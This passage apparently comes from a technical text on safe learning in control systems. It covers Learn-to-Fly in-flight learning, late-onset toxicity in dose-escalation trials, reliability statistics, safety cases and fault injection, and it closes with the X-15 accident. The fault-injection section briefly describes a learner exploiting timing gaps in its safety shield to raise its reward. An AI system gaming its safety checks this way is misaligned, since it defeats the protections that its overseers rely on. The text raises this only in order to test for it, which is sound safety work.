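The driving policy did not learn during these tests. If it had, its behaviour would have changed and the engineers would have had to estimate the probabilities again. The model check itself took about 16 seconds for a query on a model with 1.9 million states, which is fast enough to repeat for each new version of a policy but far too slow to run between two commands.

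## Planning exploration when time is short or harm appears late

A learning system can check every command on time and still schedule its trials badly. If the mission ends soon, the system may learn something too late to use it, a problem NASA's self-learning aircraft faced. If harm takes weeks to appear, as it can when doctors test new drugs, the system may repeat a bad action many times before the first warning.

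### Aircraft that learn in the air

Engineers usually design an aircraft's controller from wind-tunnel tests and computer simulations before they fly it. NASA's Learn-to-Fly project set out to replace most of that testing and simulation with learning in flight. Weinstein (2021), in *Global Nonlinear Modeling Using Automated Local Model Networks in Real Time*, compares the idea to a young bird that jumps from its nest and works out how to fly.

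According to *Learn to Fly Test Setup and Concept of Operations*, the team used a small powered aeroplane, called E1, and four unpowered gliders, which it released from a tethered helium balloon. Two of the gliders, called Woodstock, had an unusual design with joined wings, a moving tail and twelve control surfaces.

During a flight, a program on board fits an aerodynamic model, which predicts the forces and turning moments on the aircraft. For the moment that pitches the nose up or down, a simple version is

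C = θ₀ + θ₁α + θ₂q + θ₃δ

Here α is the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), q is how fast the nose is pitching, and δ is the position of the elevator, the surface that controls pitch. The program chooses the θ values that minimise the squared error over all the data so far. It can add terms such as α² if they improve the fit enough. As Snyder, Bacon and colleagues explain in *Online Control Design for Learn-to-Fly*, the program takes in data 50 times a second, revises the model five times a second and uses it to set the controller.

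Snyder and colleagues contrast this with reinforcement learning, which they consider costly for flight because the learner has to experience failure. *Flight Testing Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws* has since reported what may be the first flight of an online reinforcement learner on an aircraft in the European category for large aeroplanes.

### Choosing the test inputs

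The program can fit a good model only if the data show what each control surface does. Conventional flight tests move one control at a time in steady flight, which *Learn-To-Fly Project Overview* (Brandon, 2014) describes as time-consuming. Learn-to-Fly moved all the surfaces at once by adding a small wobble to each of the controller's commands.

Each wobble was a sum of sine waves. For example, the elevator might move at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 cycles per second and the ailerons, which control roll, at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. These frequencies were chosen so that over ten seconds every wave completes a whole number of cycles and the product of the two signals averages zero. The program can therefore separate the surfaces' effects even though both move at the same time.

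The engineers also timed the waves so that their peaks seldom coincided. Snyder, Zhao and Hovakimyan report in *L1 Adaptive Control with Switched Reference Models* that the wobbles therefore disturbed the flight path only slightly. The aircraft also had to vary its angle of attack slowly over a wide range, because a model fitted in one range can be badly wrong outside it.

A good controller interferes with these tests because it suppresses the wobbles the program needs to measure. In simulations of Woodstock, the program's estimates of some surfaces' effects were off by 30 to 50 percent, and some surfaces vibrated rapidly. Making the controller gentler did not help. The engineers eventually solved the problem by changing the list of terms the model could use.

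### How long learning took

In an earlier test, about 45 seconds of data were enough for a good model. In *Real-Time Global Nonlinear Aerodynamic Modeling for Learn-To-Fly*, Morelli describes how a pilot flew the Bat-4, a powered aircraft, through a manoeuvre that imitated a drop from altitude. The pilot slowed the aircraft with its nose high, let the nose fall and gradually raised it again, while the automatic wobbles continued. A model fitted to two of these manoeuvres predicted the next two well. A model fitted to only one predicted slightly less well, and using more than two brought little improvement, perhaps because the manoeuvres covered the same conditions.

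An aircraft must also survive until it has that model. The engineers tested this on E1 by secretly using half of its elevator to make it unstable in pitch. The learning program started with an incorrect model in which the aircraft was stable. In the harder of two such flights, E1 pitched up and down a couple of times, settled within seconds and flew to its waypoint. A human pilot could barely control the same unstable aircraft, with the stick at or near its limits.

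An adaptive controller kept E1 flying during those first seconds. It compared the aircraft's motion with the model's prediction and corrected for any difference, whatever the cause. As the model improved, the corrections became smaller. Snyder (2019), in *L1 adaptive control within Learn-to-Fly*, reports more than 30 flights with this approach. But a few bad seconds posed little danger to E1, because it had an engine, and a pilot took it to a safe height and could switch off the instability at any time.

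### How altitude limits learning

A glider has no engine, so it must learn before it runs out of height. Suppose one starts at 300 metres, sinks at 3 metres per second and needs 45 seconds to learn basic control. It then has 165 metres left. If its landing approach begins at 50 metres and recovering from a bad practice turn could take 60 metres, it must start every practice turn above 110 metres. That leaves about 18 seconds for practice. If it starts at 240 metres, it has 105 metres left after learning basic control and can't practise turns.

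These figures assume a steady glide. If the glider stalls and falls at 15 metres per second, 300 metres last only 20 seconds.

Both Woodstock flights failed. The balloon launch left the gliders with very little airspeed and an angle of attack well beyond 90 degrees. Aerodynamics are poorly understood in these conditions, so the program was unlikely to start with a good model. In the first flight, the controller immediately commanded the nose up, which raised the tail into the balloon's support structure and disabled it. The glider spiralled upside down to the ground.

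The second glider cleared the balloon and began to recover. Because the test range was small, the guidance program soon commanded a turn, apparently before the glider had learned to control itself, and the glider fell into a stalled spiral. A faulty altimeter then triggered the landing mode, which commanded the nose up. A stalled aircraft normally has to lower its nose to recover, so this command kept the glider stalled, and it never regained control.

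The first crash is weak evidence of how quickly the program could learn, because the tail broke at release. The second is better evidence that the program had too little time to learn, but the altimeter fault makes it hard to say whether a few more seconds would have saved the glider. A short review in Aerospace America (2018) called several of the project's flights successful and did not mention the crashes.

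E1 also lost control once, with a simpler autopilot. The program had calculated the autopilot's settings at half the target speed and then stopped updating them. The roll setting was 0.5, compared with 0.06 in an earlier run at the target speed. When E1 sped up, this setting was far too strong, and the aircraft rolled from side to side until the pilot took over.

### What a trial is worth near the end

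Even a safe trial may not be worth making if little of the mission remains. Suppose a trial costs c, has a probability p of finding an improvement, and the improvement saves g each time the learner uses it. With n uses left after the trial, it is worth making only if

p·g·n > c

For example, a drone might have to photograph 41 towers. A new approach path has a one-in-four chance of saving 20 seconds per tower, but trying it takes an extra 60 seconds. The expected saving is 5 seconds for each tower left after the trial.

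| Towers left after the trial | Expected saving (s) | Cost (s) | Net gain (s) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 40 | 200 | 60 | 140 |
| 20 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 12 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 5 | 25 | 60 | −35 |

A trial at the last tower saves nothing on this mission. It may still be worthwhile if later flights can use the result, in which case n should include those flights.

The calculation only helps the drone choose among trials that its deadline allows. The chance of an improvement can also fall during a mission because there is less left to discover, as with the third and fourth Bat-4 manoeuvres.

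### Why waiting can also be wrong

If the drone waits until the 21st tower to try the new path, the expected saving drops from 200 seconds to 100. A cautious designer might still want it to wait so that it gains experience before trying anything new.

Waiting can also make a useful trial impossible. Suppose the drone has 30 minutes of battery and flies out with the wind behind it. The strength of the headwind on the way back is unknown, so the drone has to reserve 12 minutes for the flight home, which leaves 18 for work. A one-minute test into the wind might show that 8 minutes are enough, which would leave 21 minutes for work after the test.

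The drone must start this test while it has at least 13 minutes of battery left, one for the test and 12 for the worst-case flight home. After that, the test is no longer permitted, and the drone has to leave with 12 minutes of battery left, even if the flight home takes only 8.

The second Woodstock glider had the opposite problem, because it had to turn before it had basic control. Snyder and colleagues suggest a supervising program that balances learning against control and lets the aircraft learn enough before it navigates. Such a program would have to schedule practice turns once the glider can fly straight but still has enough height to recover.

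### When harm appears weeks later

A drug can cause harm weeks after a patient takes it, a much longer delay than those in sensors and computers. Researchers run phase 1 cancer trials to find the maximum tolerated dose, the highest dose with an acceptable risk of dose-limiting toxicities, which are side effects severe enough to limit the dose.

*Challenges in implementing model-based phase I designs* describes the 3+3 design, some version of which most of these trials have used. Doctors give three patients a starting dose that they consider safe. If none has a dose-limiting toxicity, the next three receive a higher dose. If one does, another three receive the same dose. Once at least two of the three or six patients at a dose have had such a toxicity, doctors stop raising the dose and recommend the one below. The trial moves outwards in small steps, like a learner that expands from a known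 safe setting.

If doctors watch each group for 28 days before treating the next, testing six doses takes at least 6 × 28 = 168 days. Testing a dose in a second group adds another 28 days. A 7-day window reduces the minimum to 42 days but misses any harm that appears after day 7.

Suppose a dose causes a serious reaction in 30 percent of patients, but only a third of those reactions appear in the first week. The 3+3 design moves on to a higher dose about 49 percent of the time with a 28-day observation window, but about 91 percent of the time with a 7-day window, because only 10 percent of patients react within 7 days. With the shorter window, if a patient on the first dose has a reaction on day 27, nine other patients will have started higher doses by then.

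Waiting for complete results can take too long. *A regression based phase I clinical trial for late-onset toxicities* notes that some chemotherapy side effects may take up to a year to appear. Testing six doses in turn, with a year's wait for each, would take six years.

### Using patients who are still under observation

The continual reassessment method fits a curve linking dose to risk and uses it to choose each patient's dose, but it waits until doctors have finished observing the earlier patients. The statisticians Cheung and Chappell extended it into the time-to-event continual reassessment method, or TITE-CRM, which shortens the wait by using incomplete results from patients still under observation.

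TITE-CRM gives a patient who has had no reaction so far a weight w, equal to the share of the observation period completed, as *Practicalities in running early-phase trials using the time-to-event continual reassessment method* explains. After 14 of 28 days, w is 0.5. If the risk of a reaction over the full period is p, the method treats the probability of no reaction so far as

1 − wp

A patient who has had a reaction counts fully, no matter when the reaction occurred. The program estimates the risks that best fit all the patients' results.

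Suppose six patients receive the same dose. Three have completed the 28 days, and one of them had a reaction. The other three are halfway through without a reaction. Ignoring these three gives an estimated risk of 1 in 3, or 33 percent. Treating them as if they had finished safely gives 1 in 6, or 17 percent. If each of these three gets a weight of 0.5, the value of p that makes the results most likely is about 23 percent. The full method also uses results from the other doses and the doctors' initial estimates.

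This simple weight assumes that harm is equally likely on every day of the period. If all the reactions come in the last week, a patient who has had no reaction by day 14 provides no evidence of safety, yet counts as half a safe result. The estimate should still be 33 percent in that case. Designers can use smaller early weights if they know that harm tends to come late. They should also simulate the trial beforehand to see how often it would select a dangerous dose.

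*Study protocols of three parallel phase 1 trials combining radical radiotherapy* describes a lung cancer trial that combined radiotherapy with the drug olaparib. The trial began with a 3+3 design and switched to TITE-CRM to account for late reactions while still enrolling new patients.

### Shorter trials, more reactions

TITE-CRM saves time, but more patients may have serious reactions. *A new pragmatic design for dose escalation in phase 1 clinical trials* compares it with the 3+3 design and a newer adaptive design called STARPAC in five scenarios with different toxicity rates. The 3+3 design usually took the longest and had the fewest dose-limiting toxicities in four of the five scenarios. TITE-CRM had the most in all but one. The average number of patients with a dose-limiting toxicity was mostly three or four per trial and never more than six.

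The designs that treated more patients also had more reactions, as one would expect even if every patient received a suitable dose. TITE-CRM usually exposed patients to more harm in total, but the reaction counts don't show how much of it came from choosing doses that were too high.

The 3+3 design had a low count, but it was also the least likely of the three to find the right dose. If the right dose is the fifth, and the four below it cause serious reactions in 5, 10, 15 and 20 percent of patients, the 3+3 design has only about a 51 percent chance of reaching the fifth dose. In the other trials it stops too early, and later patients may receive a dose too weak to help them. A trial that stops after three patients at the lowest dose has very few reactions, but it doesn't find the right dose.

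The same problem can affect newer methods. *Joint TITE-CRM* presents a design that allows for delays in both harm and benefit, and compares it with other designs in 20 simulated scenarios. One of those designs did poorly when all the doses were very safe, because it raised the dose too cautiously.

### Letting the evidence set the pace

For both the gliders and the drug trials, new tests should not start faster than evidence arrives from earlier ones. TITE-CRM doesn't ensure this by itself, because patients may join faster than their results arrive. With a 28-day observation window, when the fifth patient joins, the first four have together provided the equivalent of 2.5 complete observations if one patient joins each week, but only 0.7 if one joins every two days.

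A designer can therefore require a minimum amount of evidence before each increase. If the weights at the current dose must add up to at least 2, three patients who start together and have no reactions reach that total after 19 days. Testing six doses then takes 5 × 19 + 28 = 123 days, compared with 168 for the full wait. The remaining risk is a reaction between days 20 and 28, after the next group has started a higher dose.

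For machines, it may be easier to limit the number of trials whose results are still unknown. Suppose a factory tries new motor settings on its robots, and a bad setting can take five days to damage a bearing. With one trial a day, five robots could have bad settings before the first damage appears. If the factory can tolerate only two damaged bearings at a time, it should observe no more than two trials at once. This reduces the number of trials it can run in 30 days from 30 to 12.

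A single robot needs a slower schedule. If it changes its settings every day and a bearing fails on the fifth day, engineers can't tell which setting caused the damage. They have to watch the robot for five days after each change, so they can test only six settings in 30 days. Drug trials mostly avoid this problem by giving different doses to different patients.

Delayed evidence also makes trials less valuable near the end of a mission. If the drone doesn't learn whether its new path works until ten towers later, a trial with 20 towers left can help with only the last ten. The expected saving falls from 100 seconds to 50, which is less than the 60 seconds the trial adds.

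A glider, by contrast, can't pause its descent to collect more data. If its model still predicts its motion badly, it should delay its first turn for as long as it has the height and space. Engineers can give it more time by releasing it higher over a larger test range, or reduce the time it needs by starting it with a better model.

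## Testing the system and arguing that it is safe

An assessor deciding whether a learning system is ready for service needs its training record as well as tests of its finished policy. A robot that walks perfectly by the end of training may have fallen 14 times along the way, and if it keeps learning in service, it may fall again with people nearby. The National Academies committee notes that machine-learning researchers usually evaluate a model only for accuracy, and wants them to measure computing performance, robustness and safety too.

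### What to ask for

| Measure | What the assessor should see |
|---|---|
| Violations during learning | the time and size of each one |
| Violations by the finished policy | results with the backup on and with it off |
| Takeovers by the backup | the number per hour and the margin left after each |
| Safety checks that ran out of time | the number, and the most in a row |
| Smallest time margin | the least time left before any deadline |

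Each entry also needs a date and the version of the policy that was running, as *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends for evidence about systems that change.

The total number of violations can mislead because it doesn't show when they happened. A learner with ten violations in its first hour and none in the next nine has the same total as one with a violation every hour, but only the second is still causing them. A record without takeovers may mean that the learner stayed well clear of danger or that the trigger is broken. The assessor should therefore ask for a test in which engineers force a takeover.

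The smallest time margin shows how close a system has come to missing a deadline, even if it has never missed one. Suppose two robots must finish each safety check within 10 milliseconds, and neither has ever been late. The slowest check took 7 milliseconds on one robot and 9.9 on the other. A small increase in computing load could make the second robot late.

### What trials alone can prove

If each trial fails with probability p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. When n is more than about 30, it is close to

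p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 0.3 percent. A system that fails on average once in 333 trials would still complete 1,000 without a failure about one time in 20.

To show that the failure rate is below 0.3 percent, engineers need 1,000 trials if none fail, nearly 1,600 if one fails, and about 2,100 if two fail. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, also found that each additional failure requires significantly more testing.

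The rule also depends heavily on the trials being independent. Suppose a warehouse cart makes 50 stops on each of 20 floors, and whether it fails depends entirely on the floor. The 1,000 stops then amount to 20 independent trials, and the bound is about 14 percent. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) assessed a nuclear plant's protection system and found that assuming independence can make the estimate extremely optimistic.

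Trials cannot show that a system meets the very low failure rates that aviation requires. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Engineers testing one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait to 114 years.

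Testing can still take far too long when programmers fix bugs as they appear. Butler and Finelli fitted a standard model to data from a program whose failure rate fell each time programmers removed a bug. According to the model, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required failure rate, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Slow systems are an exception. If a program makes one decision a day and engineers can test each decision in a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls from over a million years to 1.3 years. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) also argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Neither exception helps with a robot that chooses 50 commands a second.

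### Why live learning makes this harder

If the warehouse cart updates its policy after every 100 stops, the 3/n rule can only bound each version's failure rate at about 3 percent. Pooling 3,000 stops without a failure from 30 versions bounds the average failure rate at 0.1 percent. But 29 perfect versions and one that fails in 3 percent of stops would also average 0.1 percent, and the pooled bound doesn't apply to the next version.

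An assessor may be able to reuse some of the earlier evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer conditions. The assessor is 90 percent sure that summer is no more dangerous than winter. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor can be at least 84.4 percent confident that the car fails in no more than one scenario in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises that to about 89.9 percent, which is about as much as 120 summer scenarios would add.

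To use the method, an assessor needs good reason to believe that the change made nothing worse. Weather records can provide that reason for a change of season. But after a learner updates itself, the assessor can't assume that the new policy is no worse, because that is what the assessment has to establish. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software changes to future work.

The operator can limit the risk while gathering new evidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes staged deployment, in which safe operation gradually raises confidence in the system. A warehouse might run a new policy on two carts for a day before installing it on 200. This works for staged learning, but 200 carts that each learn separately would need 200 such trials after every update.

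### Joining proof, tests and monitoring

A safety case can support a stronger claim than trials alone because it also uses proof and monitoring. For the robot that has to stop for an obstacle 15 metres ahead, engineers use the formula for stopping distance to prove which speeds are safe, given how soon and how hard the robot brakes. They then test both figures on the most slippery floor the robot will use. In service, the robot measures its braking at each stop and lowers its top speed if the braking gets weaker.

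The proof should cover the backup controller, the shield and the switch, because they are small and rarely change. Verifying a large neural network is much harder. The National Academies committee says current methods can handle only networks that are orders of magnitude smaller than the best image-recognition models.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends linking each safety claim to its evidence and to the assumptions behind that evidence. These links help engineers decide what to recheck after an update. Engineers who retrain the policy but leave its connection to the shield unchanged may need to recheck only the policy, but several claims may no longer hold if they change how the shield divides up the robot's possible states.

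Monitoring can also change the assessor's confidence in a claim. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) describes a rule that raises confidence while a system operates without violations and cuts it promptly after one. The paper demonstrates the rule on a simulated driving function that detects construction cones. A designer could use the confidence level to limit what the learner may try, for example by halting exploration when confidence in the braking claim falls too low.

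### AMLAS-RL stage by stage

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) presents AMLAS-RL, a method for building a safety case in six stages. If the system fails at one stage, engineers return to an earlier one. The last column of the table adds the timing evidence that a system with hard deadlines needs.

| Stage | What AMLAS-RL produces | Timing evidence to add |
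|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | safety requirements for the learner | every deadline and the longest allowable recovery time |
| 2. Requirements | requirements that engineers can build and test | a time limit for each step in the control period |
| 3. Data | plans for training, internal tests and independent verification | a list of the slowest situations to test |
| 4. Learning | a policy, a design log and internal test results | late checks and takeovers during training |
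| 5. Verification | results from a separate team | worst-case times on the final computer |
| 6. Deployment | tests of the whole system and a log of errors | the smallest margins in service |

Imrie and colleagues applied the method to a simulated delivery vehicle. In the first stage, the vehicle had to reach its goal before running out of energy in at least 60 percent of missions. It could spend at most 20 timesteps of a mission in unsafe zones and hit an obstacle in at most 10 percent of missions. Its energy started at 250 and fell by one at each timestep whatever it did, so the energy limit was in effect a deadline.

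In the second stage, the engineers kept these requirements unchanged because the learner controlled the whole vehicle. They noted that avoiding zones and obstacles could conflict with reaching the goal. In the third stage, a separate team wrote a verification plan and kept it from the developers, so they could not tune the policy to pass it.

In the fourth stage, the developers rewarded the learner for getting closer to the goal. It lost 0.1 points for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. The policy passed the developers' 1,000 internal tests. In the fifth, the verification team ran 500 tests with random positions and 250 that started close to the obstacle. They also used 5,000 further trials to build a simplified model and calculated its probabilities by model checking.

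| Result | Required | Internal tests | Random tests | Starts near obstacle | Model checking |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reached goal in time | at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | at most 20 per mission | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Collisions | at most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle failed two requirements when it started near the obstacle, so it never reached the sixth stage. Imrie and colleagues advise returning to the third stage to review the plans. The random tests had missed the problem, which is a good argument for targeted tests.

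An assessor should still question the results that passed. With 1,000 tests, a success rate of 60.2 percent has a margin of error of about 3 points, so it does not show that the true rate is at least 60 percent. The limit on unsafe zones applies to each mission, but the tests compared it with an average, which can be under the limit even when some missions are far over it.

The published formulas for model checking also swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so as written they require a collision in at least 60 percent of missions. The reported figures fit the intended meaning, but the error shows why someone should check every formula in a safety case against the requirement it is meant to express.

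The first requirement would be far too weak for a hard deadline. About 32 percent of the internal tests ended because the vehicle ran out of time. The successful missions took 89 steps on average and had 161 left, but the average doesn't show how close the slowest ones came to the deadline.

A real vehicle would also need a limit on computing time, which none of the three requirements sets. In a mailing-list post titled *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, Kästner (2015) agrees that nobody can guarantee worst-case times on some processors. Kästner, who works for a company that sells timing-analysis tools, recommends choosing a predictable processor instead of relying on statistics. This is sound advice for a safety check with a hard deadline, because timing measurements face the same 3/n limit as other trials.

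### Causing faults on purpose

Fault injection means deliberately causing a fault to see whether the protection works. Four failures are especially likely in a system that learns under deadlines.

A worst-case time may be wrong, and the usual sign is a measured time that rises towards it or exceeds it. Engineers can delay the safety check by 5, 10 or 25 milliseconds at random moments and confirm that the program always sends its stored safe command on time. In a packet network, they can hold a packet on a link for longer than the assumed maximum and check whether the program detects the delay and uses its fallback.

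The backup may take over too late, in which case rescues end closer to the safety limit than the engineers calculated. Engineers can test for this by replacing the learner's command with the worst possible one just after a check. A robot whose backup takes over 15 metres from an obstacle may stop just in time from a steady 10 metres per second. If it accelerates at 3 metres per second squared during the half-second before its brakes act, it hits the obstacle at 6 metres per second. A test at steady speed would miss this collision. Real-DRL also tested whether a backup could cope with kicks, pushes and sudden loads.

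A learner may exploit a gap in the shield. If a shield checks a robot's position only every tenth of a second, a light robot moving at 2 metres per second could go 10 centimetres over a line and return between checks. A sign of this is that reward rises while a faster, independent sensor detects short breaches that the shield misses. To find such gaps, engineers can replace the learner with a program rewarded for causing breaches. They should also look for gaps in the requirements. Imrie and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that learns to drive everywhere in reverse, which might damage its cargo.

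Policy updates may take computing time from the safety code. Suppose updates run for one second in every minute, and 6 checks in 10,000 are late during that second but none are late otherwise. The overall rate is 1 in 100,000, which hides the higher rate during updates, so the assessor should ask for that rate separately. To test this, engineers can run the largest permitted update continuously on the robot's own computer and force a takeover while it runs.

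Fault injection can support claims of lower failure rates than ordinary trials can. If the protection handles 300 injected faults without a failure, the 3/n rule puts its failure rate below 1 percent. If the system runs for 30,000 hours without a natural fault of that kind, such faults occur less than once in 10,000 hours. Together, these bounds imply less than one unhandled fault in a million hours. Showing that directly would take 3 million hours of operation without an unhandled fault. Each bound has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, so the combined claim has at least 90 percent confidence. It assumes that real faults are no harder to handle than the injected ones and that they come one at a time.

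### The X-15 accident

Several faults occurred together on 15 November 1967, when Major Michael Adams died in the crash of an X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the only aerospace accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

The system, called the MH-96, adjusted its gain, which determined how strongly the control surfaces responded to an error. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), it raised the gain until the controls began to oscillate slightly, then kept the oscillation small. It could therefore work without accurate aerodynamic data. In thin air, where the surfaces have little effect, the gain rose to its maximum. Pilots preferred the system to fixed gains for flights out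 of the atmosphere.

The control system had only two persistent failures in 65 flights. But on two flights, the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. The same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, and because the gain was too high, pitch commands used all of the surfaces' available movement, leaving none for roll.

About a minute into Adams's flight, the motor of an experiment in a wing pod began to spark. The experiment had flown at lower altitudes without trouble, according to NASA (2015), and engineers had assumed it would be safe at any altitude. Thompson and Welsh explain in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* that the resulting electrical noise repeatedly drove the gain down. The MH-96 also used the gain to decide when to turn on the small rockets that steered the aircraft above the atmosphere, so these rockets were off for most of that part of the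 flight. Nothing in the cockpit alerted Adams.

Adams switched to manual control of the rockets but apparently misread an instrument that had two display modes. He turned the aircraft until it was flying sideways, and it went into a spin. A circuit designed to detect a failed sensor then responded to the fast rotation by switching off part of the automatic damping, again without alerting him.

The aircraft came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet, high enough that recovery was possible. But the gain had risen to its maximum, and the system failed to lower it as the air grew denser. The tail surfaces swung back and forth at full speed until the aircraft broke up. This took 17 seconds, according to the timeline in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* by Barshi, Statler and Orr.

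People on the ground had seen signs of trouble within about a minute of launch. Even so, the flight controller told Adams he was in "real good shape" 36 seconds before Adams reported the spin. The control room had no display of the aircraft's heading, according to NASA's *Michael J. Adams*, and the accident board recommended installing one. The board attributed the change of heading to distraction, a misread instrument and possibly vertigo. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the aircraft would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted the mission, and that Adams could probably have prevented the final oscillation by disengaging the MH-96.

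Thompson and Welsh say the adaptive concept was not solely responsible but "cannot be absolved". That seems fair, because the sparks, the display and the decision to continue would have been dangerous with any controller, but the MH-96 caused the oscillation that destroyed the aircraft.

The case is weak evidence of how often modern learners fail. The MH-96 adjusted its gains by a fixed rule and did not try unfamiliar actions to learn from them, so the accident is not an example of exploration going wrong. A single accident with so many causes also can't establish a failure rate.

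The accident is more useful as a warning about evidence and shared signals. The aircraft had already survived 64 flights with the MH-96. By the 3/n rule, that record is compatible with a loss rate of nearly 5 percent per flight. One disturbed signal affected both the control surfaces and the rockets. A modern learner has a similar weakness if its policy, shield and backup all depend on the same sensor.

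According to NASA, engineers had considered several of the faults harmless on their own, including the X-15's oscillation. Assessors should therefore ask for tests that combine faults. Ten possible faults make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, which engineers can run in a simulator before trying the worst combinations on the real machine. Engineers also need mathematical analysis, because Jeb Orr, who worked on the 2014 review, doubts that simulation alone would have revealed the oscillation.
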